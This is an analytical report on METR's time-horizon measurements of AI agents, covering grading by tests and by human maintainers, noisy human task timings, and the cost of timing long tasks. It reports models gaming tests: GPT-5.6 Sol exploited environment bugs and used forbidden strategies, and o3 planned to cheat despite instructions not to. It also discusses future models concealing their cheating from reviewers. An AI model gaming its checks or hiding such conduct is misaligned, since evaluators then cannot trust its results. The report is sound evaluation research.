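An honest run can also pass the tests without producing usable work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared algorithmic scoring, in which a program runs tests, with holistic scoring, in which a person judges whether the work is usable as it stands. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects. The projects' maintainers, who look after the code and decide which changes to accept, had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs, give or take 19 points.

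METR's researchers then read 15 of the agent's submissions, including four that had passed, and judged none of them ready to use. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar faults. One did not implement the main function correctly. The researchers estimated that fixing the four would take an average of 26 minutes each, about a third of the time a maintainer needed for a whole task. A success rate of zero therefore does not count a good deal of useful work. These are rough estimates by people who did not maintain the two projects, which have stricter standards than most software.

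In a larger study, METR (2026) asked maintainers themselves to review 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five AI models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The four maintainers came from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming problems whose tests OpenAI later audited. They also reviewed 47 patches by people, which the projects had accepted years before. METR did not tell them who had written which patch.

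The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so their verdicts were far from consistent. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. In the score relation, this treats the maintainers as a grader with *s* = 0.68 and *f* = 0, which assumes they never accept a bad patch.

On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 percentage points above the maintainers' acceptance rate before the adjustment and 24.2 points above it afterwards. These gaps imply that about 58% of the patches passed the tests, while about 23% were acceptable to the maintainers before the adjustment and 33% after it. Some rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or did not solve the problem.

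The study doesn't show that the models couldn't produce acceptable work. They had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise a patch after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. But it also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, and all four passing submissions in the 2025 study would have needed tests added.

### Whether the slope differs too

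The tests overstated the success rate, but they could still have shown the right rate of improvement. METR counted every patch that failed the tests as unacceptable, which sets *s* to 1 for the tests. With 58% of patches passing and 33% acceptable, the tests passed about 36% of the unacceptable patches (*f* ≈ 0.36). If *f* had stayed at that value, the gap between the two scores would have shrunk as the models improved, because better models write fewer unacceptable patches.

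METR found that the gap instead widened by 9.6 points a year, so *f* must have risen if this result is real. The change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 shows how *f* can rise. Few additional patches from the newer model were accepted, but many more passed the tests and fell short only on code quality, which is an improvement that the acceptance rate doesn't measure.

The evidence for a difference in slope is weak. The difference had a standard error of 5.5 points a year, and when METR included only models that were the best available at their release, it fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, scikit-learn, the gap narrowed. METR considers only the difference in level well established.

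METR also converted both sets of verdicts into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' verdicts. If that ratio held for every model, the trend line would keep its slope but shift down by about 2.6 doublings. At METR's estimate of 89 days per doubling, agents would reach any given horizon about eight months later. This estimate is rough because the problems in SWE-bench Verified cover a narrow range of lengths and the 89-day figure comes from other tasks.

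### One set of runs, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR calculated three very different time horizons from the same runs, depending on how it counted the cheating.

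| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not published |

Suppose a model makes ten runs at tasks that take people 20 hours. It succeeds honestly in two, fails honestly in three, and passes by cheating in five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if evaluators discard those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Its 50% horizon would appear longer than 20 hours only if cheating counts as success.

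Counting cheating as failure assumes the model could not have done the task honestly, which underrates a model that takes a shortcut on work it could have done. Discarding the runs where it cheated assumes it would have succeeded in them as often as in its honest runs on similar tasks, which overrates the model if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Counting cheating as success treats finding a loophole as equivalent to doing the work. If reviewers catch all the cheating, the success rate the model would have had without cheating must lie between the rate that counts cheating as failure and the rate that counts it as success.

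METR considers none of the three horizons a robust measurement, because all of them depend heavily on which runs it identified as cheating. Discarding those runs left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour figure is far beyond what the task suite can measure. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

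The choice of rule also determines the apparent trend. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 under the usual rule. It was behind Claude Mythos Preview, which had reached at least 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out in February with a horizon of about 12 hours, so a reader could conclude that OpenAI's newest model was no advance on it. If cheating counts as success, however, the horizon had doubled more than four times in under five months.

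METR concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing systems, based on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a sensible way to judge the risk from one model, but the conclusion is not new evidence about the trend, because it depends partly on assuming that the trend continued.

### Why the error grows with capability

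Counting cheating as success raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon by a factor of about 1.4 in November 2025 and Sol's by a factor of at least 24 seven months later. Sol cheated more, but its horizon was also near the upper end of METR's scale, where a few runs have a large effect on the estimate. At six runs per task, the five longest tasks supply only 30 runs. METR's Joel Becker told Timothy B. Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

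These comparisons cover only the cheating that METR found. Undetected cheating counts as success under all three rules. Suppose that on long tasks a model succeeds honestly in 20% of runs and passes by cheating in another 40%. If reviewers catch 95% of the cheating and mark it as failure, the measured success rate is 22%. The rate rises to 40% if they catch half of the cheating and to 50% if they catch a quarter, and at 50% the length of those tasks would be the model's 50% time horizon.

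Cheating becomes harder to catch as models improve. METR's researchers could easily recognize it when a model described its strategy openly, but otherwise they sometimes had to know the task well and read the code closely. They expect clever solutions to become increasingly hard to tell from tricks. Longer runs also leave more to read. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt, METR's highest limit so far, although the model gained little from going beyond 5 million. Looking for suspiciously high scores doesn't help on pass-or-fail tasks, because a successful cheat gets the same score as an honest solution.

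A fall in detected cheating could mean that models cheat less or that they hide it better. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misconduct was easy to see, and said it could become more concerned if later models showed much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. If a new model cheats as often as Sol but hides it better, more of its cheating runs will count as successes, and its measured time horizon will rise even if its abilities have not changed.

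Telling models not to cheat may not stop them. When METR added such instructions to one task in 2025, the instructions made almost no difference, and OpenAI's o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. But METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat, so the rate depends partly on the test. This weakens any comparison between models that METR tested with different prompts.

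### Honest runs that fail

Tests can also reject good work, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed. METR looked for this error by reading failed runs from an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Some tasks relied on tools the agent did not have, and others had ambiguous instructions. Leaving out seven such tasks raised the final version's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR warns that this procedure is highly biased because METR examined only failed runs.

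In METR's study, maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. OpenAI found many more flaws, but it looked only at problems that o3 often failed, and it checked whether the tests or descriptions were faulty, while METR checked whether particular failed patches were good enough to accept. A patch can fail an unfair test and still be bad for another reason. METR's sample was also small and not random. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be consistent with a true rate as high as 19%.

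Faulty tasks lower the measured horizon and undetected cheating raises it, but the two errors don't necessarily cancel out in a trend. Leaving out the seven faulty tasks raised the horizons of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by about 28% each, so it barely affected the comparison between them. Cheating can vary much more between models. If reviewers miss more cheating in newer models while faulty tasks lower every model's horizon about equally, the measured trend will be too steep.

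People can avoid some of these errors by grading the finished work themselves, though only for a few runs. METR did this for two programming projects, a program that tells users when and where to stargaze and a text-based adventure game. The early and final versions of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max together made five attempts at each project. All ten failed, as GPT-5's attempts had. One attempt at the stargazing program got notably further than GPT-5 had, but this improvement would not show up in a count of successes. METR also could not place the projects precisely on its time scale, because it had estimated only that each would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours.

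## How timed humans set the time-horizon scale

Even if reviewers marked every run correctly, a model's time horizon would still depend on how long METR thinks each task takes a person. People's times for the same task vary a lot, and for many tasks METR has only an estimate.

### From timed attempts to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes how METR built its scale. METR recruited professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents, while METR recorded their screens and paid bonuses for success and speed.

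A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. For two times, this is the square root of their product, so a task that took one person 2 hours and another 8 has a length of 4 hours. The ordinary average would be 5 hours. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicts models' success better than the ordinary average does. According to METR, using the ordinary average would make task lengths about 25% longer.

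METR sets some task lengths in other ways. Its own staff timed the shortest tasks, which take 1 to 30 seconds. It assigns 8 hours to each of a few machine learning research tasks from a set called RE-Bench, because people had 8 hours to get the best score they could. A model succeeds at one of these tasks if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. When METR has no usable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate. Fithian found that it did this for 29% of the 228 tasks in the current suite.

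METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures on these tasks:

**p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))**

Here *t* is the length of a task and *p* is the model's probability of completing it. A program finds the *h* and *β* that best fit the model's results, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer.

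A success rate of 80% means four successes per failure, and solving the formula for that rate gives

**80% horizon = h(1/4)^(1/β)**

For *h* = 12 hours and *β* = 0.6, the factor (1/4)^(1/0.6) is about 0.099, so the 80% horizon is about 71 minutes. With *β* = 1 it would be 3 hours. The first pair of values is close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, and gives these predictions:

| Task length | Predicted success |
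|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 71 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

### Failed attempts

Leaving out people who failed makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose half of all engineers need 4 hours for a task and the other half need 16, but the session ends after 8. Only the faster half finish, so the recorded length is 4 hours, while the geometric mean for everyone would be 8. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* raises this problem for HCAST, the set that supplies most of METR's tasks longer than a minute. It says that sessions mostly ended at eight hours and that people could drop tasks when they were making no progress.

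Kwa and colleagues acknowledge the bias and consider it worst for the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. They left out failures because many had causes that don't apply to models. Some people lacked the right expertise or seemed to lose interest, and the pay scheme rewarded giving up early and moving to an easier task. Survival analysis could include the failures by treating a failed five-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than five hours. METR says this would increase both the measured task lengths and the models' horizons.

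The failures also make it hard to say what human performance is. Kwa and colleagues calculated a 50% horizon for the people as they did for models and got about 1.5 hours, although METR paid people to spend up to 8 hours on a task. They think the pay scheme made this figure artificially low. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, argues that evaluators should compare models with the success rates people achieved. If people complete only 30% of 10-hour tasks, a model that completes 40% of them is ahead of people, even though 10 hours is beyond its 50% horizon. By this argument, METR's trend understates progress towards human-level performance.

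### Context and pay

The people METR timed were new to the projects they worked on, so they took longer than employees would have. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a handful of real jobs from METR's own code, and contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. Adding simple comments to ten files took a maintainer less than 5 minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. No model fully succeeded at that job in about 30 runs.

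The contractors' times predicted the models' success better than the maintainers' times did, so a 12-hour horizon is best read as 12 hours of work by a skilled newcomer. If the same ratios between contractors' and maintainers' times held for long tasks, a maintainer would need between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours for that work. But the ratios come from only four comparisons, all on jobs that took maintainers 20 minutes or less.

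Pay could bias the measured task lengths in either direction. Witkin objects that METR paid people by the hour and gave the speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task, so most people earned more by working slowly. This would make tasks look longer. The reward for giving up early removes slow attempts, which makes tasks look shorter.

The incentive could be stronger for estimated lengths. Nobody completed the HCAST contributor's task while being timed, so METR's estimate relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both of them earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor says they were both honest but still distrusts the estimate, because METR's data list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

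### How noisy the lengths are

In March 2026, soon after correcting a mistake in its curve fitting, METR published an analysis of how much such choices matter. It compared the times of different people who completed the same tasks, and compared estimates with the times people later achieved. It concluded that about 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of estimates within a factor of four. Under METR's model of the noise, averaging four successful attempts would put 80% of tasks within a factor of about 1.65 of their true length.

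Random errors of this size cause a systematic error at the top of the scale. Suppose 20 tasks each really take 6 hours, and METR times one person on each. About two would get a recorded length of 16 hours or more. A list of the longest tasks will therefore include some that are much shorter than recorded, and a model that solves them will seem to have completed very long tasks.

This bias works in the opposite direction from the one caused by failed attempts, which makes long tasks look too short. METR's analysis did not account for failed attempts, so it does not show which effect is larger.

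METR first tried treating every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task. This reduced recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15% and had less effect on older models. Some models still had horizons above 8 hours, which METR takes as a sign that the results are not mainly due to tasks with badly overestimated lengths. However, once tasks are capped at 8 hours, any horizon above that is an extrapolation.

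### Estimating the horizon without noise

Nobody can remove the noise from the recorded lengths directly. METR therefore used a method called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), which adds more noise to see what happens and then works backwards:

1. Estimate the existing noise. METR used a standard deviation of 0.78 in the logarithm of a single timed attempt and 1.05 for an estimate.
2. Multiply the recorded lengths by random factors, so that they become noisier by a known amount, and recalculate the horizon. METR did this 200 times for each amount of added noise.
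3. Fit a curve to the relationship between added noise and the horizon. If *λ* = 1 stands for adding as much noise as the data already contain, METR's curve is the observed horizon times e^(*bλ*), where *b* measures how strongly the horizon responds.
4. Follow the curve back to *λ* = −1, the point at which the original noise would be gone.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction reduces the 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. This implies that doubling the noise would raise the horizon by about 57% on average, to almost 19 hours. Noise blurs the relationship between task length and success, which flattens the fitted curve. A strong model succeeds at more than half of most kinds of task in the suite, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Flattening also lowers the 80% horizon, so the correction raises it by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes.

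The result is very uncertain. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contain, 95% of outcomes fell between no change and a 150% increase. METR cannot rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60% for the best models.

SIMEX also requires the right assumption about where the noise comes from. If people's times scatter around a task's true length, adding more scatter imitates the original error. But an expert might give the same typical value, say 10 hours, to a group of tasks whose true lengths vary around it. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that SIMEX would then overcorrect, and that the simulations look similar in both cases. In Zhao's example, which estimates a different quantity from METR's data, the excess was 5.5% with noise like that of single attempts and 9.9% with noise like that of estimates.

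Correcting for noise lowers the 50% horizons of the newest models on the trend line but barely changes those of models before Claude Opus 4.5. The reduction for Opus 4.6 is about two thirds of a doubling, or two months of progress at 89 days per doubling.

### Models near the end of the scale

METR has no tasks longer than about 30 hours. A curve with a 12-hour horizon still predicts 37% success at 30 hours, so most of its lower half lies beyond the longest task. The suite has many tasks that are easy for a weaker model and many that are too hard, and these fix the model's curve on both sides of the 50% point. For a model like Opus 4.6, the 50% point depends heavily on the shape of the curve and on results from much shorter tasks.

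METR showed that better results can lower a model's 50% horizon. When it changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, Opus 4.6 sometimes fails at very easy tasks where the curve predicts near-certain success. Those failures flatten the fitted curve, which pushes the 50% point out to longer tasks. Without them, the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

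A few tasks can affect a model's measured horizon just as much. About 15% of the suite's tasks have public solutions, and leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5–10%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of runs, up from 0% to 50% for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Opus 4.6 also did well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere, so METR suspects that the drop only reflects how much the horizon estimate depends on a handful of tasks.

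The table lists METR's estimates for Opus 4.6. The figures for the 8-hour cap and the shared slope are calculated from the percentage changes METR reports.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard fit | 11 h 59 min |
| Tasks capped at 8 hours | about 10 to 11 h |
| Success assumed on all tasks under 15 minutes | about 9 h |
| Same slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Noise correction | 7 h 38 min |
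| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

The highest and lowest values differ by more than a factor of two. METR says reasonable alternatives mostly stay within its published confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. But nearly all the alternatives it tried for recent models lowered the 50% horizon, so the standard figure is at the high end of plausible estimates. One alternative, the shared slope, predicted success on unseen tasks better than the standard fit.

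### What the errors do to the trend

METR's main claim is about the slope of the trend, and it does not claim to know any one model's horizon precisely. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and one of its researchers wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. METR has since narrowed the intervals for recent models by increasing the number of tasks of 8 hours or longer from 14 to 31.

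The slope stays the same if every task length is wrong by the same factor. METR also argues that errors that grow with task length would have little effect on the long-run slope, because the lengths span a roughly 10,000-fold range. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon at 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. That is nearly 12 doublings, and they estimated that each took 207 days. If METR had overestimated the lengths of long tasks by a factor of two relative to short ones, there would have been nearly 11 doublings, each taking about 226 days. Even a tenfold error would lengthen the doubling time to only about 290 days.

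The argument is weaker for recent progress. At 89 days per doubling, the horizon doubles about four times in a year. If the lengths assigned to the tasks that determine the horizon at the end of that year were overstated by a factor of two relative to those at the start, one of the four doublings would be a measurement error, and the real doubling time would be almost 120 days. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempts.

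Witkin argues that errors in the task lengths distort the slope. He suggests that very short tasks take everyone about the same time, but that specialists might finish long ones much faster than the people METR recruited. If specialists needed the same time for a 1-minute task and a tenth of the time for a 10-hour task, the two tasks would be 5.9 doublings apart instead of 9.2, and a doubling time of 207 days would become about 320.

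The little evidence on this point suggests the opposite. When METR compared the contractors with its maintainers, the contractors took 14 to 19 times as long on three 5-minute jobs, but only about 5.5 times as long on a 20-minute job. Kwa and colleagues also watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If familiarity with the work saves proportionally more time on short tasks, specialists' times would spread the tasks further apart, and the trend would be steeper than METR's. But these comparisons don't include the long tasks that Witkin's argument is about.

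Witkin is right that METR's confidence intervals leave out errors in the human times, since METR resamples tasks and runs but keeps each task's length fixed. Kwa and colleagues tested for random errors separately, by multiplying every task's length by a random factor, and found that this barely changed the date at which the trend reaches month-long tasks. That test would not reveal an error that consistently affects long tasks more than short ones.

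The HCAST contributor expected such an error. Timed tasks tend to be easier and their lengths are probably too short, while estimated tasks tend to be harder and their lengths may be too long. Together, these errors would make the trend too steep. But when the contributor repeated METR's analysis with only the timed tasks, the result was almost the same, possibly because most of the estimated tasks were so hard that no model had solved them, so their lengths made little difference. The contributor warned that this might not hold for later models.

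Zhao's analysis of METR's newer data shows that the source of the task lengths can now matter, at least for more detailed conclusions. Zhao used repeated runs to check whether a model's risk of failure grows more than proportionally with task length. Under several untested assumptions, Zhao found that it did for nine of the ten strongest models when all tasks were included, but for none of them when only timed tasks were.

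### The number of tasks and the choice of curve

Critics have also pointed out that few tasks determine the recent part of the trend. The original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most for the best models of 2025. In an exchange with METR that illustrates the effect of small samples, the HCAST contributor kept only the HCAST tasks that METR had never published, and at first reported that the projected date for month-long tasks moved back by years.

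A METR author replied that this left 32 of the 170 tasks, which by itself makes the uncertainty about 2.3 times as large. It also removed all the very short tasks, so older models had no successes and the trend covered two years instead of six, which makes the slope about three times as uncertain. Together, the two changes make the uncertainty nearly seven times as large. Using the trend for 2024 and 2025, the METR author found that the 80% range for the date ran from early 2026 to mid-2047. The contributor put the very short tasks back in and corrected the post. The date then moved by half a year with all models, and by two years with only models since GPT-4o.

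The reply supports METR's long-run trend but concedes that, without the very short tasks and the old models, the data provide little evidence about the slope. Another METR author was most confident in the paper's claim that there is some exponential trend on these tasks, less confident in the doubling time, still less in the exact horizons, and least in how far any of this applies to real software work.

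Fithian's independent analysis does not support another criticism, that fitting a logistic curve makes steady exponential growth almost inevitable. The fit for each model does not use its release date, so the method does not require horizons to rise at a steady rate over time. The precise shape of the curve also seems to matter little for comparisons between models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler (2026)*, a study of mathematical programming problems, fitted both METR's curve and an exponential decay. The two gave similar rankings of the models and horizons of the same order of magnitude.

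Fithian did find a problem with the scale itself. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI systems, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Allowing for this changed the horizons of several GPT-4-era models but hardly affected those of the strongest ones.

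Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model, which is not expressed in human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996 on a logarithmic scale). On this evidence, METR's trend describes growth in ability quite well, but the conversion into hours is less reliable. Difficulty also may not keep rising steadily with task length beyond 30 hours. If it levelled off there, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, a small gain in ability could make the measured horizon several times longer.

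## What it costs to time people on tasks of days and weeks

METR could settle many of these doubts by timing more people on long tasks, but people who can do such tasks are rarer and cost more, and METR needs longer tasks as models improve. METR notes in its *February 2026 progress report* that its original tasks mostly took contractors 8 hours or less, and that it must build much longer ones.

### What METR has paid for so far

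METR's 2025 paper on HCAST, its main task set, reports 563 timed attempts by people, which took more than 1,500 hours in total, or a little under three hours each. David Rein, who led the work on HCAST, roughly estimated the cost on the podcast AXRP (episode 47, recorded in September 2025) as at least tens of thousands of dollars and possibly the low hundreds of thousands. At $100 an hour, 1,500 hours would cost $150,000.

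Creating the tasks has cost METR more than timing people on them, according to Rein. METR either writes a task from scratch or adapts existing work to its software. Using existing work gives METR more confidence that a task resembles what people do in their jobs. But Rein expects timing to become the larger expense at some point, because METR pays people for their time and tasks could grow to take weeks or months.

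Rein says longer tasks also require more specialized expertise, which costs more, and that people fail at them more often. One of METR's harder tasks is to find two inputs that produce the same output (a collision) in a modified version of MD5, an old hashing algorithm. Experts have published attacks on the original algorithm, but a person has to understand the algorithm well to adapt one. Rein thought METR had only an estimate of how long this task takes people, with no timed attempt.

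Hiring less qualified people would be cheaper, but METR wants times from people who would plausibly do the task in their jobs. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, objected that timing only such people could hide differences in difficulty. A simple differential equation may take someone who knows how to solve it only as long as multiplying two-digit numbers, although far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR wants to separate a task's length from the expertise it requires. He said models can already answer questions that very few people can, yet often fail at longer jobs that demand less knowledge.

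### The price of one task

If a share *p* of attempts succeed, METR needs *n*/*p* attempts on average to get *n* successful ones. With *L* for the hours per attempt and *w* for the hourly wage, the expected cost is

**cost per task = *n* *L* *w* / *p***

The table shows what three successful attempts would cost. The wages and success rates are invented, but they follow the pattern Rein describes.

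| Task length | Hourly wage | Success rate | Attempts needed | Cost per task | Cost of 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $100 | 60% | 5 | $4,000 | $80,000 |
| 24 hours | $100 | 50% | 6 | $14,400 | $288,000 |
| 40 hours (a working week) | $125 | 40% | 7.5 | $37,500 | $750,000 |
| 167 hours (a working month) | $150 | 30% | 10 | about $250,000 | about $5 million |

METR's suite already includes at least one task of about 24 hours. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, describes a program that has to match payments across time zones and currencies without counting any twice. The task has 3,000 words of instructions and a listed length of 23 hours 37 minutes in METR's data.

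The month-long task is about 21 times as long as the 8-hour one but costs about 63 times as much, because the wage is 50% higher and people fail more often. The ten attempts at the month-long task would take 1,670 hours, about as long as people spent on all 563 HCAST attempts.

The formula assumes that failed attempts last as long as successful ones. The month-long task costs about $163,000 if people who fail give up halfway on average, and about $119,000 if they give up after a quarter of the time. Survival analysis could use the unfinished attempts, but Rein thinks METR would need more people per task to learn much from it, which would reduce the savings.

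METR could also settle for one successful attempt, which would cut the cost of the month-long task to about $84,000. Under METR's model of the noise, the typical error in the recorded length would then rise from a factor of about 1.8 to a factor of up to three.

### Keeping up with the models

If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year. The tasks METR uses to measure them have to get longer at the same rate, so its budget for timing people would have to grow eightfold each year even if wages and success rates stayed the same. If wages rise and success rates fall as they do in the table, the budget would have to grow about 17-fold each year.

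METR cannot shorten the wait for people to finish by spending more. An attempt at a month-long task takes at least a month, during which the horizon grows by about 19%. To collect ten attempts in the same month, METR would need ten qualified people who are all free then. If it could find only one at a time, the ten attempts would take ten months, and the horizon would grow more than fivefold in the meantime. If a task took longer than four months, the horizon would double before the first person finished.

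METR can start timing people on tasks of a given length before models can do them, but then it has to choose and pay for the tasks months or years before it knows which ones will be useful. In September 2025, Rein expected models to reach a 16-hour horizon in the autumn of 2026, but METR had credited Claude Mythos Preview with at least 16 hours by June.

### Five timed tasks out of 31

METR already had few long tasks with measured human times in January 2026, when it released a larger task suite. It had measured human times for only five of the new suite's 31 tasks of 8 hours or more (16%), compared with six of 14 in the old suite (43%).

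The extra tasks still narrowed METR's confidence intervals. The upper end for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But these intervals leave out errors in the human times, so a task with a guessed length narrows them as much as one on which METR timed several people.

In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by only 14%, because random errors in many task lengths partly cancel out. But if all the lengths were off in the same direction by the typical difference between two people's times, every horizon would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

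The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger people on harder tasks, and asked METR for the data. Rein's comments make this plausible, since long tasks need more specialized experts. If those experts also work faster than the people who timed the short tasks, long tasks will look shorter than they should and the measured trend will be too flat.

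METR had so few long tasks that it had trouble measuring the best models. Lee reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy." METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite.

Developers can also prepare more easily for a small number of tasks, deliberately or not. *How to game the METR plot* points out that they can hire data vendors to produce training tasks of the same kinds, such as cybersecurity contests. It suggests that developers have other reasons to train on such tasks, but the effect on METR's measurements would be the same as if they had meant to influence them.

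### The longer tasks of November 2026

Early in 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, predicted that METR's evaluation team might struggle to create similar software tasks that could measure horizons through the end of the year. AI agents had already written imperfect versions of a web browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications. Such projects would take people many weeks or months, so it no longer seemed likely that at the end of the year the best agents would still fail half the time on tasks that take people 24 hours.

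Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America reports that it adds tasks with much longer estimated human times than the original ones, and open-ended tasks that require judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a working week. The Information's report gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

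Rein said on AXRP that a time horizon of about 40 hours, a working week, would make him and his colleagues at METR much more concerned, because developers might then hand weeks of research to AI systems and speed up AI progress. He called this a rough heuristic and said he had become less confident in it after a METR experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Measuring a 40-hour horizon well requires tasks considerably longer than 40 hours, and timing people on such tasks is expensive. At the wage and success rate in the table's last row, three successes on a 100-hour task would cost $150,000.

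Errors in the estimated task lengths can greatly distort the measured rate of recent progress. If the horizon rose from 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September, it doubled about every four months. If the long tasks take half as long as METR estimates, Astra's horizon is 20 hours and the doubling time is nine or ten months. If they take twice as long, the horizon is 80 hours and the doubling time is about two and a half months. This comparison uses only two models, which METR may have measured with different tasks, so it exaggerates the uncertainty in a trend fitted to many models.

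### Estimates of length

An expert can estimate in minutes how long a task takes, but METR's estimates are often wrong by a factor of two or more, and experts may tend to err in the same direction on tasks that nobody has finished. To measure such a bias, METR needs to time people on only some of the estimated tasks and compare their times with the estimates.

The comparison still requires a fair number of tasks. Suppose METR gets three successful attempts on each of five long tasks, and the estimates and times vary as much as they do on its existing tasks. It could then determine the estimators' average error only to within a factor of about 2.7 in either direction, with 95% confidence. With 20 tasks, the factor would be about 1.65. Those 20 tasks would cost $80,000 if each took 8 hours and $5 million if each took a month. METR would also have to choose the tasks at random, because timing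 people only on tasks they were likely to finish would not show how accurate the estimates are for the rest.

METR has also used a language model to estimate task lengths, which costs almost nothing. But the model may have learned about task lengths from the same kind of human guesses, so its agreement with experts is weak evidence that both are right.

### Work that people have already done

Another way to save money is to collect tasks from finished projects, which someone else has already paid for. Rein mentions this as one way for METR to keep measuring horizons affordably. A company's records may show when a project began and ended, but they seldom show how many hours people spent on it. They also tend to leave out abandoned projects, and if the finished work is public, it may be in models' training data.

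OpenAI tests its agents on its researchers' own assignments and estimates how long each would take a person, TechRadar reports in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Between March and October 2026, the share that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for assignments of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those of four to eight.

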